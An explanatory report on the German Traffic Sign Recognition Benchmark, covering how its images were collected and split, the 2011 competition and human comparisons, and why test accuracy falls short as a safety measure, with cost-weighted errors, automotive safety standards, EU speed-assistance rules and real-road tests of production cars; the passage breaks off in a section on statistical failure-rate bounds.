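# The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and the limits of accuracy as a safety measure

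## The dataset, the task and the scores

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public set of 51,840 photographs of German road signs in 43 classes, such as "stop", "yield" and "speed limit 30". Three researchers at the Ruhr University Bochum and one at the University of Copenhagen built it for a competition in 2011 and released all of it afterwards. Researchers have used it ever since to train and compare image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It owes much of its fame to a program that recognised the signs in the competition's final more accurately than the people who took the same test.

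### From camera picture to label

A car that reads signs has to find the sign in the camera picture and then work out which sign it is. In *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2024) call these steps detection and classification, and note that a sign may fill only 30 × 30 pixels of a 1,280 × 960 road picture. GTSRB tests only classification. Every image contains one of the 43 kinds of sign, already cut out of the larger picture with a narrow border around it. A system therefore loses no points for overlooking signs on the road or for reporting one where there is only an advertisement.

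The classifier receives the cropped image as a list of numbers. A picture scaled to 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, comes to 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and this count is the *input dimension*. Out come 43 scores, one per class. A standard last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores z into positive values that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_43))

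The classifier's answer is the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence. For a clear photograph of a 30 sign, the output might be 0.97 for "speed limit 30", 0.02 for "speed limit 80" and 0.01 shared among the other 41 classes. The formula makes the 43 values add up to one for any image, even one without a traffic sign, so a confidence of 0.97 does not necessarily mean a 97% chance that the answer is correct.

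Most of the best classifiers on GTSRB are *convolutional networks*. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a high value wherever the patch beneath it fits a certain pattern, such as a stretch of red rim. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so that edges combine into curves and curves into something like the digit 3. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the right class gets the highest score on as many training images as possible.

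*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a small example network that computes the scores from a 32 × 32 colour image. It applies 16 filters, halves the grid's width and height by averaging, then applies 32 more filters and halves both again. That leaves 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, which two ordinary layers reduce to 128 and then to the 43 scores. Nearly all of the network's roughly 273,000 adjustable weights are in the step from 2,048 to 128.

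### How the organisers built the dataset

The images come from about ten hours of video. *Man vs. Computer*, the 2012 paper by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues that documents the full dataset, describes daytime drives on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010. The camera recorded 25 frames a second. Annotators marked and labelled the signs by hand, producing 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes.

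A car that passes a sign films it many times over. The series of images of one sign is a *track*, and the raw tracks ran from about 5 images to about 250, depending mostly on how fast the car was going. Left like that, the dataset would have filled up with near-identical shots of the signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits. The organisers therefore applied three rules, in this order:

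1. Drop every track with fewer than 30 images.
2. Drop every class with fewer than 9 tracks.
3. Where a track has more than 30 images, take 30 of them at equal intervals.

The rules removed 688 signs and 27 classes, leaving 51,840 images in 43 classes. At 30 images per sign, that makes 1,728 signs. Each class needed at least nine usable tracks to be included, so rare kinds of sign are missing from the dataset.

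Keeping 30 pictures of each sign, rather than only the sharpest, is useful because a sign's appearance changes a good deal as the car approaches. The sign is tiny and coarse at a distance and larger but often blurred by motion close up, and the light and background shift in between. The signs measure from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. The competing programs all needed images of one fixed size, so they first resized each picture, which removes detail from the large ones and adds artefacts to the small ones.

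The organisers then divided the signs at random, with about three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. They kept the mix of classes the same in both sets and, more importantly, never split a track between them. If frame 12 of a stop sign were in the training set and frame 13 in the test set, a classifier could score well by memorising that particular sign and its background. Stallkamp and colleagues note that for two earlier studies of sign recognition, it was unclear whether pictures of the same sign had ended up in both sets. The organisers also shuffled the test images so that nobody could use a sharp picture to infer the label of a blurred one next to it.

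*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) lists 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, which match the released files but total one fewer than the published figure. Each track has 30 images of one sign, so the test set shows only 421 different signs and is much less informative than 12,630 unrelated photographs would be.

The score is *test accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Every error counts the same, whichever two signs the classifier confuses.

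### The competition of 2011

The contest had an online stage and a final. In the online stage, in January 2011, teams had three days to label a first test set. At the start they could upload as many attempts as they liked and see each score at once. More than 20 teams took part, and a few submitted large numbers of entries that seemed to differ only in their settings. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe this problem as overfitting in their report on the stage, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. A team that keeps whichever settings score best ends up with settings that suit these particular images, so the score overstates how well its program would do on new ones. The organisers introduced a limit of ten submissions during the contest. The best result was 98.98%.

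The final took place on 2 August 2011 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, with test images that no team had seen. The rules on the competition's website, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, allowed one submission per team and about 80 minutes of computing. The table shows the scores of the three leading teams, the two human results and the organisers' simple baseline. The error counts are calculated from the percentages, so they are approximate.

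| Classifier | Test accuracy | Errors in 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks (team IDSIA) | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best individual human | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average human | 98.84% | 147 |
| Multi-scale convolutional network (team Sermanet) | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest (team CAOR) | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear classifier (organisers' baseline) | 95.68% | 546 |

The winning team, from the Swiss institute IDSIA, trained many convolutional networks and averaged their outputs. Each network took a 48 × 48 colour image, or 6,912 input values. The team added contrast-adjusted copies to the training data and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled each training image slightly every time it went through a network. Training took about two hours per network and about 50 hours altogether. Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to misclassify different images, so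 the other networks often outweigh one network's error.

Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University entered the multi-scale network. It took grey 32 × 32 images and passed the output of both early and late layers to the final classification step, so it used both fine detail and overall shape. The random forest took a majority vote of 500 decision trees. It classified each image from a summary of the edge directions in each part, rather than from raw pixels. The organisers supplied this summary to all teams, and their own baseline, a far simpler linear method, used it too and scored within half a percentage point of the forest. A simple method with no learned features therefore already gets more than 95% of GTSRB right, and later methods have competed over the remaining four or five points.

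### Where the human figures come from

The two human scores come from different experiments. For the average, Stallkamp and colleagues gave each of 32 people a random batch of 400 test images, so that exactly one person classified each image. Participants saw the crop at its original size, an enlarged copy and an enlarged copy with stronger contrast, then clicked on one of 43 buttons. The average of 98.84% is therefore the accuracy of a pool of people, some of whom may have received harder batches than others.

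For the other figure, the organisers had one person classify all 12,630 test images over several sessions. They chose the best scorer of eight candidates who had all classified the same 500 images from outside the test set. That person classified 99.22% of the test images correctly.

The committee's lead over this person is about 30 images, as many as a single sign contributes to the dataset. The organisers compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of them got right. They found that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.01366), assuming the images are independent. The same person beat every other program in the final by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance.

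There are reasons not to read the result as "better than a human driver", and the organisers give some of them. The set-up was unfamiliar to the participants and did not resemble real traffic. Drivers have the road around the sign to go by, and they see the sign for more than one frame. The annotators who made the official labels also had more to go on than the participants, since they worked from the full camera pictures. Clumsiness played a part too, at least in the online stage, where 36 people took a similar test on a screen that jumped to the next image after every click, and some reported accidental answers. (The printed human score for that stage, 99.81%, stands in the ranking below 98.97%, so it is probably a misprint for 98.81%.)

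The best individual made mistakes only on signs 45 pixels across or smaller. Most of these signs were still some way off, and a driver would get a better look at them a moment later. The programs, however, became less accurate again on the very largest images, where the sign is close and motion blur is strong.

### Scores since 2011

The top score on the public leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, is 99.71%, or about 37 errors. It belongs to a convolutional network with three "spatial transformers", which learn to shift, turn and crop the picture before the rest of the network processes it. The leaderboard lists only the lower of the two human figures, 98.84%, so one entry at 98.97% ranks above "Human Performance" even though it scored below the best individual.

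The organisers stopped taking submissions in July 2020, so later records come from researchers' own tests. The highest accuracy in recent literature is 99.91%, about 11 errors, which *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) credits to Triki and colleagues in 2023. At that level, a handful of unreadable or badly cropped images can decide the ranking, so it is weak evidence of which classifier is better.

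Newer work mostly starts from large general models. A vision-language model learns from a vast number of pictures paired with text, and can then classify an image by choosing the written class name that fits it best, without any training on signs. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and it works poorly on GTSRB. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports 41.1% for the original CLIP model, which OpenAI released in 2021. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports 48.29% for a similar model, and 98.65% once that model has trained on GTSRB. A larger model reaches 99.16% after such training, slightly below the 2011 committee.

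Chat models that accept images do somewhat better. In *Decomposing Visual Classification*, Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models 901 GTSRB images, each from a different track, and the list of 43 classes. GPT-4o classified 65.97% of the images correctly and Qwen-VL Max 39.88%. When the researchers instead led the models through a tree of simpler questions about shape, colour and content, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50.10%. Yet GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the same questions correctly when told which sign it was. It evidently had the facts about German signs but could not apply them reliably to a small, blurred crop.

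A zero-shot score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and better prompting closes much of the gap. *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o reached 89% when given written descriptions it had first generated from clean drawings of the signs. The same group's multi-step method later reached 93%. However, the 89% comes from a sample of 100 images, on which CLIP scored 16%, against 41.1% on the benchmark itself. Sampling error would move CLIP's score by only about seven points either way, so the model version or the wording of the class names probably explains most of the difference.

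Blur cannot fully explain the chat models' low scores either. *SignRAG* (2025) includes a test with 303 clean drawings of regulatory signs from the US state of Ohio, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model both scored under 10% when asked directly. A system that first looked up similar designs in a database reached 95.58%. Picking one exact name out of 303 is harder than picking one out of 43. All these chat models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well do better.

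A middle case between full training and none is a classifier trained on traffic signs, but not German ones. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images from around the world and trained 19 models with all the German data left out. On GTSRB these models scored between 90.1% and 95.0%. All scored below the linear baseline of 2011, though the comparison is rough because they had to choose among up to 454 classes. The baseline also had the advantage of training on pictures from the same camera and the same drives as the test images.

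### Distances between images

Test accuracy records whether each answer was right, but not how close the classifier came to giving a different one. Researchers describe this closeness geometrically. An image of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and the surface where two regions meet is a *decision boundary*. If we blend a photograph of a 30 sign step by step into a photograph of an 80 sign, the answer changes at some step because the blended image has crossed a boundary.

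The *margin* of an image is its distance to the nearest boundary in any direction, which may be much shorter than the distance to a real picture of another sign. A *perturbation* δ is a list of 3,072 small changes to add to the image x. The margin of x is the size of the smallest δ for which the classifier labels x + δ differently from x.

Two measures of the size of a change are in common use. The *Euclidean norm* is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *maximum norm* is the largest change to any single value. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and all 3,072 values in a picture of a stop sign are brightened by 0.01. Nobody would notice the change. Its maximum norm is 0.01, and its Euclidean norm is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. A change of 0.55 to one colour value of one pixel has the same Euclidean norm, but its maximum norm is 55 times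 as large, and it shows up as an off-colour dot. A limit on the maximum norm therefore allows the faint change and rules out the dot, while a limit on the Euclidean norm allows both or neither.

An *adversarial example* is an image that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. For example, adding a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a stop sign can make the classifier label it "speed limit 80". Adversarial examples exist wherever a correctly classified image has a small margin, and the classifier can be highly confident in the wrong answer. A classifier could get all 12,630 test images right and still have an adversarial example close to every one of them, because the test includes only those images and not the ones around them.

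## Which sign errors are dangerous, and what safety requires

Test accuracy also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. A car that reads "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20" drives a little too slowly, while one that reads it as "speed limit 80" may speed through a village. Either mistake counts as one error among the 12,630 test images in GTSRB.

### The equal-cost rule

Stallkamp and colleagues counted all errors equally on purpose. Their reason was that every sign is equally important, no matter how often it appears.

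The rule does not quite achieve this, because it counts images and the classes differ greatly in size. The test set has 750 images of "speed limit 50" but only 60 of "speed limit 20", and those 60 show only two physical signs. A classifier that got those 60 wrong and everything else right would score 99.52%, enough to beat the committee that won the competition. Averaging the accuracies of the 43 classes would give each class the same weight and lower this classifier's score to 97.7%. Even then, the score would be the same whether the classifier had read the 20 signs as 30 or as 120.

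### Which signs the classifiers confuse

The organisers also sorted the 43 classes into six groups of similar signs and published the accuracy for each group. The "unique" group holds four signs with distinctive designs: stop, yield, priority road and no entry. Derestriction signs end an earlier limit or ban, and mandatory signs are blue discs with white arrows. Danger signs are the red-rimmed triangles.

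| Group | Test images | Committee | Best human | Average human | Multi-scale network | Random forest | Linear baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 4,170 | 99.47% | 98.32% | 97.63% | 98.61% | 95.95% | 95.37% |
| Other prohibitions | 1,500 | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.13% | 96.80% |
| Derestriction | 360 | 99.72% | 98.89% | 98.89% | 94.44% | 87.50% | 85.83% |
| Mandatory | 1,770 | 99.89% | 100% | 99.72% | 97.18% | 99.27% | 97.18% |
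| Danger | 2,790 | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.67% | 98.03% | 92.08% | 93.73% |
| Unique | 2,040 | 99.22% | 100% | 100% | 98.63% | 98.73% | 98.63% |

By these percentages, the committee misread about 22 speed limits, 26 danger signs, 16 unique signs (stop, yield, priority or no-entry) and 4 others. The best individual misread about 70 speed limits, 22 danger signs and 6 others, but no unique signs. The committee therefore does better only if errors on unique signs are not much worse than other errors. If each counts three times as much, the committee's total rises from 68 to 100, slightly more than the individual's 98.

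However, that reversal depends on very few signs. One priority-road sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors, which means it caused at least 11 of the 16 errors in the unique group. About half of the 30 images of this sign were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished, and the committee misread those.

A *confusion matrix* shows which signs a classifier mixes up, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. For every method except the multi-scale network, Stallkamp and colleagues found that the errors clustered in two blocks, one for speed limits and one for danger signs. Within each block, the classifier had recognised the general shape of the sign but not the number or icon. Typical confusions were between the exclamation mark of the general danger sign and the traffic-light sign, and between the winding road and the leaping deer, which both have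 dark pixels along a diagonal.

Confusing two signs from the same group is less serious for danger signs than for speed limits. A driver warned of a winding road instead of deer will probably still slow down. But a speed limit sign's message is its number, so a classifier that gets everything right except the number reports the wrong limit.

The linear baseline also easily mistook other round signs, and some of the unique ones, for speed limits. The organisers attributed this to the training data, a third of which shows speed limits. The random forest avoided this problem because each of its trees learned from a different random sample. It misread about 13 of the other prohibition signs, compared with 48 for the baseline, but it did worse on danger signs. The two methods' overall scores are nearly equal and don't show these differences.

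### Weighing errors by their cost

A score can take these differences into account by giving each kind of error its own cost. Let P_ij be the share of all test images that show sign i and get the answer j, and let C_ij be the cost of that confusion, with a cost of zero for right answers. The *expected cost* per image is the sum over all pairs of classes:

R = Σ_i Σ_j P_ij × C_ij

If every error has a weight of 1, R is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. Test accuracy is therefore also a weighted score, one that gives every error the same weight.

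Two imaginary classifiers each make 68 errors in 12,630 images, which gives both an accuracy of 99.46%. Harmless mix-ups have a severity score of 1, and dangerous ones, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, have a score of 100. Classifier A makes only harmless errors, for a total of 68. Classifier B makes 60 harmless errors and 8 dangerous ones, for a total of 860, so its expected severity per image is almost 13 times as high.

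Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, scored real GTSRB classifiers in this way. They adapted failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a machine can fail and rate each by likelihood and severity. They assigned a level to every possible confusion between two of the 43 classes. Level 0 means no safety risk, as when a classifier takes a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing. Level 1 means minor effects, and level 2 means a possible serious accident. For example, reading a speed limit of 60 as 50, 70 or 80 is level 1, while reading it as 100 or 120 is level 2. A level 1 error carries a penalty of 1 point, and a level 2 error carries a penalty of 10.

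The researchers trained three networks of different designs and also combined them by weighted votes. They set the weights using half of the test images and measured the results on the other 6,315. One vote weighted each network according to its risk score, so that safer networks had more influence. For another, GPT-4o chose the weights from the confusion and severity tables. The error counts and total costs in the table below are calculated from the published figures.

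| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors | Level 2 | Level 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 368 | 45 | 155 | 605 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 166 | 20 | 62 | 262 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 118 | 17 | 27 | 197 |
| Vote with GPT-4o's weights | 98.50% | 95 | 13 | 42 | 172 |
| Vote with risk-based weights | 98.40% | 101 | 11 | 24 | 134 |

Accuracy predicts the total cost of a system's errors fairly well when systems differ widely in accuracy. In all three single networks, between 12% and 14% of the errors were severe, so the networks with fewer errors also had fewer severe ones. Accuracy is less reliable for comparing systems with similar scores. The vote with GPT-4o's weights was the most accurate system in the table, yet its total cost was 28% higher than that of the risk-weighted vote.

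The difference in severe errors, 13 versus 11, is too small to mean much. When Gao and colleagues split the test images again, each vote made 14 severe errors. The more accurate vote still had a higher total cost, but only by 10%.

The harm each error would cause can also change which answer a system should give. Suppose a classifier's output for a blurred sign is 0.9 for "speed limit 80" and 0.1 for "speed limit 30". Acting on 80 when the sign is a 30 causes 100 units of harm, and acting on 30 when it is an 80 causes 5. The expected harm of choosing 80 is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and that of choosing 30 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The system should therefore choose 30, even though its assigned probability is much lower. With these values, it should choose 80 only if the probability of 80 exceeds 100/105, or about 95%. This policy lowers accuracy because the system will misread some 80 signs. It also requires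 reliable probabilities, which a softmax output does not guarantee.

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) uses a more cautious version of this rule, which averages over the worst 10% of possible outcomes instead of all of them. Financial analysts call this measure *conditional value-at-risk*, and it gives more weight to rare disasters than the plain average does. If an answer has a 4% chance of causing €50,000 of damage and otherwise causes none, its average cost is €2,000, but its average cost over the worst 10% of cases is €20,000.

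The researchers chose ten GTSRB signs and made a table of costs, in thousands of euros, from estimated fines and vehicle damage. They gave a network trained on the normal dataset images with added noise and reduced resolution, as if the car were some distance away. They estimated how likely each sign was from several noisy readings and chose the answer with the lowest risk. They judged the result by the car's action, such as stopping or going slowly, rather than by the label. This method picked the right action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most likely sign.

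When the picture was very poor, the method usually output "construction", which means the car should go slowly and with caution. Several of the ten signs call for the same action, so confusing them carried no penalty. The test used simulated noise and no actual driving, though, so the method's advantage may be smaller on a road.

### Who sets the costs?

Liu and colleagues call their costs specific to the user, which points to the main objection to this approach. The harm from a misread sign depends on the situation as well as on the two signs. A fixed table has a single number for reading 30 as 80, even though that error is far more dangerous outside a school at eight in the morning than on the same street at midnight.

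Some entries in the published severity tables are doubtful. Gao and colleagues assign level 0 to misreading a stop sign as a general danger sign, although a car that made this error might enter a junction without stopping. They also give the same top severity to reading 120 as 60 and reading 60 as 120. By contrast, *On-road driving* from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, says that overestimating a limit can be dangerous, while underestimating it can frustrate drivers.

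Both views can be right, because the danger of an error also depends on how the car uses the reading. If the dashboard only shows 60 on a motorway with a limit of 120, the driver can ignore it. If the car brakes hard to reach 60 with a lorry close behind, the low reading may be the worse mistake.

The equal-cost rule is also a fixed cost table, and a much less plausible one, so none of this justifies it. A sensible way to handle the disagreement is to score classifiers under several reasonable tables. If one classifier scores best under all of them, the exact costs do not matter. If the ranking changes, as it does for the committee and the best human, the choice between them depends on which errors one most wants to avoid, and measuring accuracy more precisely will not settle it.

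### From a wrong label to an accident

Safety engineers start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a car accelerating when it should not. ISO 26262, the main international standard for failures in vehicle electronics, rates a hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is in which the failure would be dangerous.
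- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or other people could still prevent the harm.

The three ratings together determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D. S3, E4 and C3 together give level D, and each step down on any scale usually lowers the result by one level. The lowest combinations of ratings need only ordinary quality management.

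The same misreading can fall at either end of the risk scale, depending on how the car uses it. If a car only displays 80 in a 30 zone and any driver could easily disregard the display, the event rates C0 and needs no special safety level. If the car speeds up by itself near pedestrians and leaves the driver no time to react, the event could rate S3, E4 and C3. Because the classifier makes the same error in both cases, testing the classifier alone cannot show whether the error is acceptable.

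A rough calculation shows how much the rest of the system can contribute to safety. If a classifier misreads one sign in 1,000, one misreading in 50 happens where it could cause an accident, and the driver or another part of the car fails to catch one in 20 of those, the result is 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20, or one dangerous uncorrected error per million signs. Halving the share that goes uncaught would reduce that rate as much as halving the classifier's error rate.

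The multiplication is valid only if each fraction already takes the earlier ones into account. For example, the low sun that washes out a sign for the camera may also dazzle the driver. If so, even a driver who is usually attentive will miss more than one in 20 of the signs that the classifier misreads.

Other sources of information have similar gaps. A digital map can show that a reading of 80 is implausible on a residential street, but it may be out of date, and it is least useful at roadworks, where a temporary sign overrides the stored limit. Later camera frames may correct an early mistake, unless the same glare or dirt spoils all of them. Radar cannot read signs, but if the system misreads a stop sign, radar can still detect a car crossing the junction.

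Sign frequencies in the dataset also differ from those on the road, because the mix of classes reflects only the organisers' own drives and their rules for selecting images. A realistic estimate of P_ij would multiply how often a given car meets sign i by how often the classifier labels that sign as j. The benchmark can help estimate the classifier's error rate, at least for conditions like those in its pictures, but a manufacturer has to get the frequency of each sign from real journeys.

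### Standards for systems that fail without breaking

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A classifier that misreads an overexposed priority sign has no such fault. Its hardware works and its program runs as written, but it does not recognise signs well enough to classify that picture correctly.

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by shortcomings in a function or in how engineers have built it. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system to do more than it can.

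One of its central ideas is the *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns a weakness into hazardous behaviour. For the committee's priority sign, the weakness is a reliance on the yellow centre and the triggering condition is strong overexposure. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the known hazardous area by improving the function or restricting where it operates. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long test drives, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

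A fixed test set is more useful for known hazards than for unknown ones. If developers know that overexposure is a problem, they can collect overexposed images and measure the error rate on them. A high score on GTSRB is weak evidence about conditions that the dataset hardly contains, such as night or snow. Under ISO 21448, developers choose acceptance criteria for the vehicle and have to justify them. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy.

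ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 as a companion document for machine learning. It applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and covers undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level" caused by insufficient outputs of the AI, systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

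The document's purpose is to help manufacturers build an *assurance argument*, a structured case that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, with evidence for each step. The table of contents from ISO shows how much such an argument has to cover:

- **Requirements.** Developers define the range of inputs the system has to handle, limit the occurrence of inadequate outputs, and choose metrics and thresholds.
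- **Data.** The datasets need a safety analysis, requirements of their own, verification, validation and later maintenance.
- **Testing.** There are separate steps for the AI component, for the system that contains it and for the safety of that system in use, with a discussion of virtual and physical tests.
- **Operation.** Manufacturers collect data from the field, reassess the argument periodically, and retrain and reapprove the AI where necessary.

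In this scheme, a benchmark result is evidence from component testing. It supports the argument only if there is reason to think that the benchmark's images represent the intended use and that the errors it counts are the relevant ones. The specification does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, and it allows both numerical targets and qualitative arguments. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it and accept different error rates for the same sign.

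### The EU rule for speed assistance

European law is more specific about one use of sign recognition, *intelligent speed assistance*, which tells drivers the speed limit and either warns them when they exceed it or tries to hold the car to it. The EU has required it in every new car since 2024. The technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which the European Commission amended in 2023. A car may work out the limit from road signs, electronic map data or both, so the rules apply to the whole system rather than to an image classifier.

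The main test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least 25% of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. Testers then calculate the share of the distance on which the car had the right limit:

correct share = (distance with the correct limit / total distance) × 100%

The system passes if this share is at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. It can therefore be wrong for up to 40 km of the drive. The test may end early, after more than 300 km, if the result has stayed within five percentage points over the last 50 km.

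A separate test checks whether the car can recognise signs missing from its map, such as those at roadworks. Testers drive past at least three different speed-limit signs, including an electronic one. The car must show the correct limit for each sign no later than two seconds after passing it. Three signs are enough to catch a system that relies entirely on its map, but too few to give a good estimate of its error rate.

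Both tests exclude many of the conditions in which cameras struggle. The signs must be of standard design, correctly positioned, unobstructed and free from significant damage, and the camera must have a clear view for at least one second. The tests also exclude blinding sunlight, as well as fog, heavy rain and snow that affect visibility. The system does not have to handle limits that depend on factors such as the time of day, the weather or whether the car is towing a trailer, and may assume the most common case instead.

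The rules make up for some of this by leaving the driver in charge. Drivers can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch the system off, although it comes back on at the next start. If the car has no reliable reading and shows an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number. The owner's manual must state that the driver remains responsible for observing the actual limit. A 90% threshold is easier to defend for a display that a driver can check against the signs on the road than for a car that obeys signs without supervision, where it would be far too low.

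Beyond the test drive, manufacturers must look for difficult situations in the different member states and document how their system handles them. They must also maintain the required reliability for at least 14 years after building the car. If the system depends on map data, updates must be available at least once a year and be free for the first seven years.

Like test accuracy, the passing score still doesn't reflect how dangerous each error is. A kilometre with 80 on the display in a 30 zone counts the same as a kilometre with 70 on the display in an 80 zone. Because the score is measured by distance, it also gives little weight to places where the limit changes often.

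Suppose a 400 km route consists of 300 km of open road with 30 speed limit changes and 100 km of town streets with 100 changes, one every kilometre. A system gets the limit wrong on 20 of the one-kilometre town stretches and right everywhere else. It is correct for 380 km, or 95% of the distance, and just reaches the minimum of 80% in town. But it is wrong after 20 of the 130 changes, or 15%, and all of those errors are on streets where people walk and cycle.

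### How production cars perform

In 2026, the British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research measured how much the two ways of counting differ in practice. Its team drove three cars for more than three weeks, covering just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) on many kinds of road. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the share of the distance over which the cars displayed the correct limit, and the share of limit changes after which they displayed the correct new limit.

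| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's overall threshold of 90% by distance. The BMW and the Tesla were almost level on that measure, but the BMW was wrong after about 10% of changes and the Tesla after about 17%. The MG was wrong after roughly one in four. The testers ignored response times of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so short delays do not explain these results.

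These figures are much lower than the accuracy of over 99% that classifiers reach on GTSRB, but the tasks are very different. The car has to find the sign, decide whether it applies to its lane, read it, and combine the reading with map data that may be wrong. Some of the Tesla's errors came from poor map data in the countryside and others from illuminated signs. The published results do not separate errors by cause, so they do not show how often the image classifiers failed. The sample is also small, although Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars.

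The cars also differed in the size of their errors. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually 10 mph too high or too low when it was wrong, while the BMW was much further off. The BMW therefore made the fewest errors but also the largest. Without the full list of readings, we can't work out which of the two cars' errors would be expected to do less harm overall.

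The testers repeatedly saw 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph on the displays, none of which is a legal speed limit in the UK. A list of valid limits would let the car reject such readings without any improvement in its sign recognition. The list would not help when the camera reads a 30 as an 80 in a country that uses both.

An impossible speed limit on a display is mostly an annoyance, but some cars also set their speed by it. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) defines "intelligent adaptive cruise control" as a system that takes its set speed from the detected limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. Without confirmation, a false reading can make the car brake or accelerate suddenly, which Thatcham warns increases the risk of a collision.

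Al-Ani said that frequent errors were also leading drivers to switch the speed warnings off. Those drivers lose the correct warnings too, and a count of misread signs doesn't include that loss. Al-Ani suggested that systems should get at least 90% of speed-limit changes right, which only the BMW did.

Consumer tests have begun to measure performance where the speed limit changes. Until 2025, Euro NCAP used a route of only 100 km. Since 2026, its testers have driven each model more than 2,000 km in at least three countries and compared the displayed limit with the true one at thousands of points. Euro NCAP considers real roads essential because signs and conditions vary too much for a test track.

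Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), an earlier draft of the European test, awarded two points for more than 80% accuracy measured by distance and another two for more than 80% measured by event. Based on the results of Thatcham's drives, the BMW and the Tesla would have earned all four points, and the MG only the two for distance.

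## What a test score can prove about the failure rate

All of these scores come from a limited number of signs, but a manufacturer also needs to know how often a system will misread signs that were not in the test. Statistics can put an upper limit on that rate, but the limit depends on how many independent trials the test contains. GTSRB has 12,630 test images but far fewer independent trials.

### The rule of three

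Suppose a classifier gets every test image right. Its failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a classifier that rarely fails can get through a finite test by luck. If the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The confidence level means that a classifier with a higher failure rate would have made at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

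For 12,630 independent images, the limit is 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,200. But the test images show only 421 physical signs (12,630 / 30). If each sign counts as one trial, the limit is 3/421 = 0.71%, or about 1 in 140. This second limit is valid even if the classifier's answers for the 30 images of a sign are always all correct or all incorrect. Both limits, and the intervals and p-values below, were calculated for this report from the organisers' counts, not taken from the cited papers.

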